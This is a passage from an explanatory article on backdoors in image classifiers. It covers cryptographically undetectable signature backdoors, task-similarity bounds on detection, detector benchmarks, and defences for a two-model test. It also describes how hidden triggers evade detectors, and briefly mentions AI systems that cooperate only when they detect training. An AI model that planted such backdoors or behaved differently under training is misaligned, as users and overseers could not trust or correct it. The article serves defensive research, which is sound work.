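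Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. Shan and colleagues' signature check also looks inside a model, but it compares activations with those of a known trigger. Thomas Read found a counterexample that shows how such checks can fail. His logical formula differs from a much simpler original on only one input, yet at every step, each possible pattern of incoming values occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A defender who checked each step for unusual values would find none, even on the trigger. So ordinary-looking activations in g don't prove that a backdoor was inactive. This is mainly a problem with hostile backdoors, since a defender who plants a backdoor can give it a conspicuous signature.

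The researchers are more broadly interested in AI systems that might cooperate when they detect signs of training and stop when those signs are absent. They acknowledge that the random trigger is a flaw in the analogy between backdoors and these systems, because nothing would make such a system stop cooperating on a randomly drawn input.

### A backdoor that no search can find

Obfuscation hides a trigger from a defender who is already looking at it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a backdoor whose trigger nobody can find without a key, which raises the question of what would happen if a defender used such a backdoor for her copy.

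The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can efficiently forge one. To plant the backdoor:

1. Divide each input into a message and a part that could hold a signature. In a picture, the signature could go into the least significant bits of the pixels, where nobody would see it.
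2. Run a signature checker beside the original classifier.
3. If the signature is valid, change the answer. Otherwise return the original classifier's answer.

Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature. If functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert exist, no efficient algorithm can do that without the secret key. This holds for someone who can query both models, and even for someone who can read the backdoored model's full description and might see the signature checker there.

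If this model were the copy in a two-model test, the test would almost never flag a natural picture by mistake. If one natural picture in a million made the models disagree, anyone could find a disagreement by trying a few million of them, which the guarantee rules out.

The copy would catch almost no attacks, for the same reason. PGD is an efficient search whether it is run on f, on g, or on both models together, so it has only a negligible probability of finding an input on which the models differ. When an attack fools f, g returns the same wrong label, and the test misses the attack.

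Unlike a copy triggered by a yellow square, this copy would prevent an attacker from flooding the defender with false alarms, because she can't produce new signed pictures even after seeing examples. But this advantage doesn't make up for missing the real attacks.

A defender doesn't have to plant a backdoor of this kind, so the theorem doesn't rule out a useful two-model test. But it shows that a low false-flag rate is not evidence that attacks will trigger the backdoor.

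A useful copy must disagree with the original on the inputs attackers search and agree with it on natural images. Hiding the backdoor better tends to lower both the detection rate and the false-flag rate, while enlarging the trigger region never lowers either. The defender makes progress only with changes that affect attacks and natural inputs differently, such as a better choice of trigger direction.

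### Measuring the distance between two tasks

A backdoor can also fall between the yellow square and the signature, partly hidden but still possible to find. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures how far a backdoor departs from a model's normal work. It treats a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. In the normal task, pictures of a panda with a yellow square are rare and have the label "panda". In the backdoored task, the attacker makes such pictures more common and labels them "teapot".

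The distance between two distributions, D and D′, is

dist(D, D′) = max over h of [ average of h under D − average of h under D′ ],

where h can be any function with values between 0 and 1. We can think of h as a detector that gives each example a suspicion score. A distance of 0 means that no detector can separate the two tasks even on average, and a distance of 1 means that some detector can separate them perfectly.

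To compare backdoors that work on different sets of pictures, Tang and colleagues divide this distance by the probability of the pictures the backdoor works on, and call the result α. They also use κ, which measures how much more likely those pictures are to occur naturally without the trigger than with it, so a trigger with a high κ is very rare in nature.

Their result for model outputs is the one closest to the two-model test. On triggered pictures, it says,

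average probability of t from the backdoored model − average probability of t from a clean model ≤ ακ.

If ακ is 0.3 and the clean model gives "teapot" an average probability of 10%, the backdoored model gives it at most 40%. The result assumes that both models' outputs match the true probabilities for their tasks, and that the attacker shows triggered pictures during training at the rate that makes the distance smallest.

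The bound applies to probabilities, and labels can differ even when the probabilities are close. If f gives a picture "panda" 60% and "teapot" 40%, and g gives the reverse, the probabilities differ by 20 points but the labels disagree. Tang and colleagues designed an attack, TSA, that exploits this. Its trigger moves a picture close to the clean model's decision boundary without crossing it, and the backdoored model learns to put the picture on the other side. On CIFAR-10 the trigger worked 99.85% of the time, although the backdoor's distance was small.

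A defender with the clean original would see most of these disagreements by comparing the two models' labels. But retraining drift causes similar-looking disagreements near ordinary decision boundaries, so she would have trouble telling whether the backdoor caused a given one.

### How separable the activations can be

Tang and colleagues derive another bound for detectors that look at activations. Such detectors take pictures that receive the same label and check whether their activations form two groups, one from normal pictures and one from triggered ones. The researchers model this as Hotelling's test, a standard statistical test of whether two groups have different averages. The larger its statistic, T², the clearer the difference. They compare activations from a clean model with activations from a backdoored one, and find that

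T² ≤ λ · [ n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) ] · α².

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pictures in the two groups, and λ is large if the activations hardly vary in some direction. Halving α reduces the bound to a quarter. With 1,000 pictures in each group, the factor in square brackets is 500, and with 10,000 it is 5,000, so larger groups can reveal a smaller difference.

This bound needs more assumptions than the one for outputs. The activations in both groups must be normally distributed with the same spread, and both groups must be large. Real activations may not be distributed this way, and a defender who has flagged a single picture doesn't have a large group. A small α limits how far apart the averages can be, but a large α doesn't guarantee that they are far apart.

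In experiments, the distance predicted detection well. Tang and colleagues trained 800 clean models and 4,800 backdoored ones, then ran six detectors on them. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where 50% accuracy is chance. The distance column gives α divided by a measure of how common triggered pictures were in training. Change sizes are straight-line distances between pictures with colour values from 0 to 1.

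| Backdoor | Distance | Accuracy of the best detector | Estimated κ | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (visible patch) | 0.98 | 100% | about 400 | 2.37 |
| SIG (faint waves) | 0.99 | 100% | about 420 | 2.72 |
| WB (activations close to normal) | 0.67 | 86% | about 55 | 2.86 |
| CB (two pictures mixed) | 1.00 | 100% | about 60 million | 17.37 |
| IAB (different trigger for each picture) | 1.00 | 98% | about 45,000 | 5.96 |
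| TSA | 0.37 | 63% | about 22 | 3.13 |

These detectors judged whole models without access to a clean original, so their accuracy isn't the detection rate of a two-model test. A better detector might also work better against TSA, since Tang and colleagues found that existing detectors did worse than the distance would suggest against the most hidden versions of their attack.

Both bounds mainly limit people who search for hostile backdoors, because an attacker can make α small. A defender who wants to recognise her own backdoor can make α large, as BadNet's patch does. But Tang and colleagues show, by approximating retraining as a linear process, that a backdoored model's parameters must differ from the clean model's by at least an amount proportional to α. A more conspicuous backdoor may therefore require more retraining and cause more drift.

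The estimates of κ and the sizes of the changes also matter for her choice. A high κ should mean few false flags, because natural pictures rarely look like triggered ones. But an attacker looking for a small adversarial change is unlikely to mix in a whole second picture. An attack that changes each colour value by up to 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 1.74 on the same scale, which is less than any of the six triggers moves it. Such an attack could still reach the trigger region without reproducing the full trigger.

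In the experiments on vision transformers, small-change attacks made little use of visible patches, even though BadNet's patch looks like a good compromise by these numbers, with the smallest change of the six and a fairly high κ. The total size of a change doesn't measure how it is spread over the pixels, and a patch concentrates it in a few. The estimates of κ are also rough, because they depend on a second network that models how likely each picture is.

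### A limit on any test of single inputs

The same distance gives a limit that applies to the defender as well, whether or not she planted the backdoor. Let D be the distribution of attacks and D′ the distribution of natural inputs. A rule that flags or passes each input is one possible h, with the value 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. Therefore

detection rate − false-flag rate ≤ dist(attacks, natural inputs).

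If the distance is 0.6, a test that catches 95% of attacks must flag at least 35% of natural inputs. To catch 95% of attacks while flagging only 0.1% of natural inputs, the defender needs a distance of at least 0.949. These limits still apply if she adds more copies or compares probabilities, as long as she judges each input separately.

For faint, pixel-by-pixel changes, the distance may be close to 1, because such patterns rarely occur in ordinary photographs. The limit then barely restricts detection, but the defender still has to find a rule that comes close to it. The signature backdoor shows that comparing two models can fail completely even when the distance is large. The limit matters more for attacks like those on the phishing detector, where people cropped and blurred images much as ordinary users do.

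Planting a backdoor can change the distance only if it changes what attackers submit, which may happen when g answers users. Otherwise, the backdoor affects only which of the attackers' pictures the defender flags.

### When somebody else trained the original

All of this assumes that f itself contains no planted backdoor. A defender who bought or downloaded f can't be sure of that, so the limits on finding hostile backdoors apply to her too.

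*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* gives a second construction, for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the parameters and training data. Comparing f with g wouldn't help much either, because g starts as a copy of f and inherits the hostile backdoor. If that backdoor survives retraining, the hostile trigger makes both models give the same wrong label.

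Retraining doesn't necessarily remove a hostile backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* proves that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers as before, but gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves all its parameters unchanged. If f were such a network, g would keep the hostile backdoor however long the defender retrained it. She would at least notice a problem, because her own trigger would never work and the two models would agree on every picture.

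She could try to neutralise a hostile backdoor without finding it, by averaging a model's answers over many slightly noisy versions of each input. The paper proves that this removes the effect of changes much smaller than the noise. But she has to know roughly how large the hostile change is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that survives the averaging. Applying the same averaging to g could also weaken her own backdoor.
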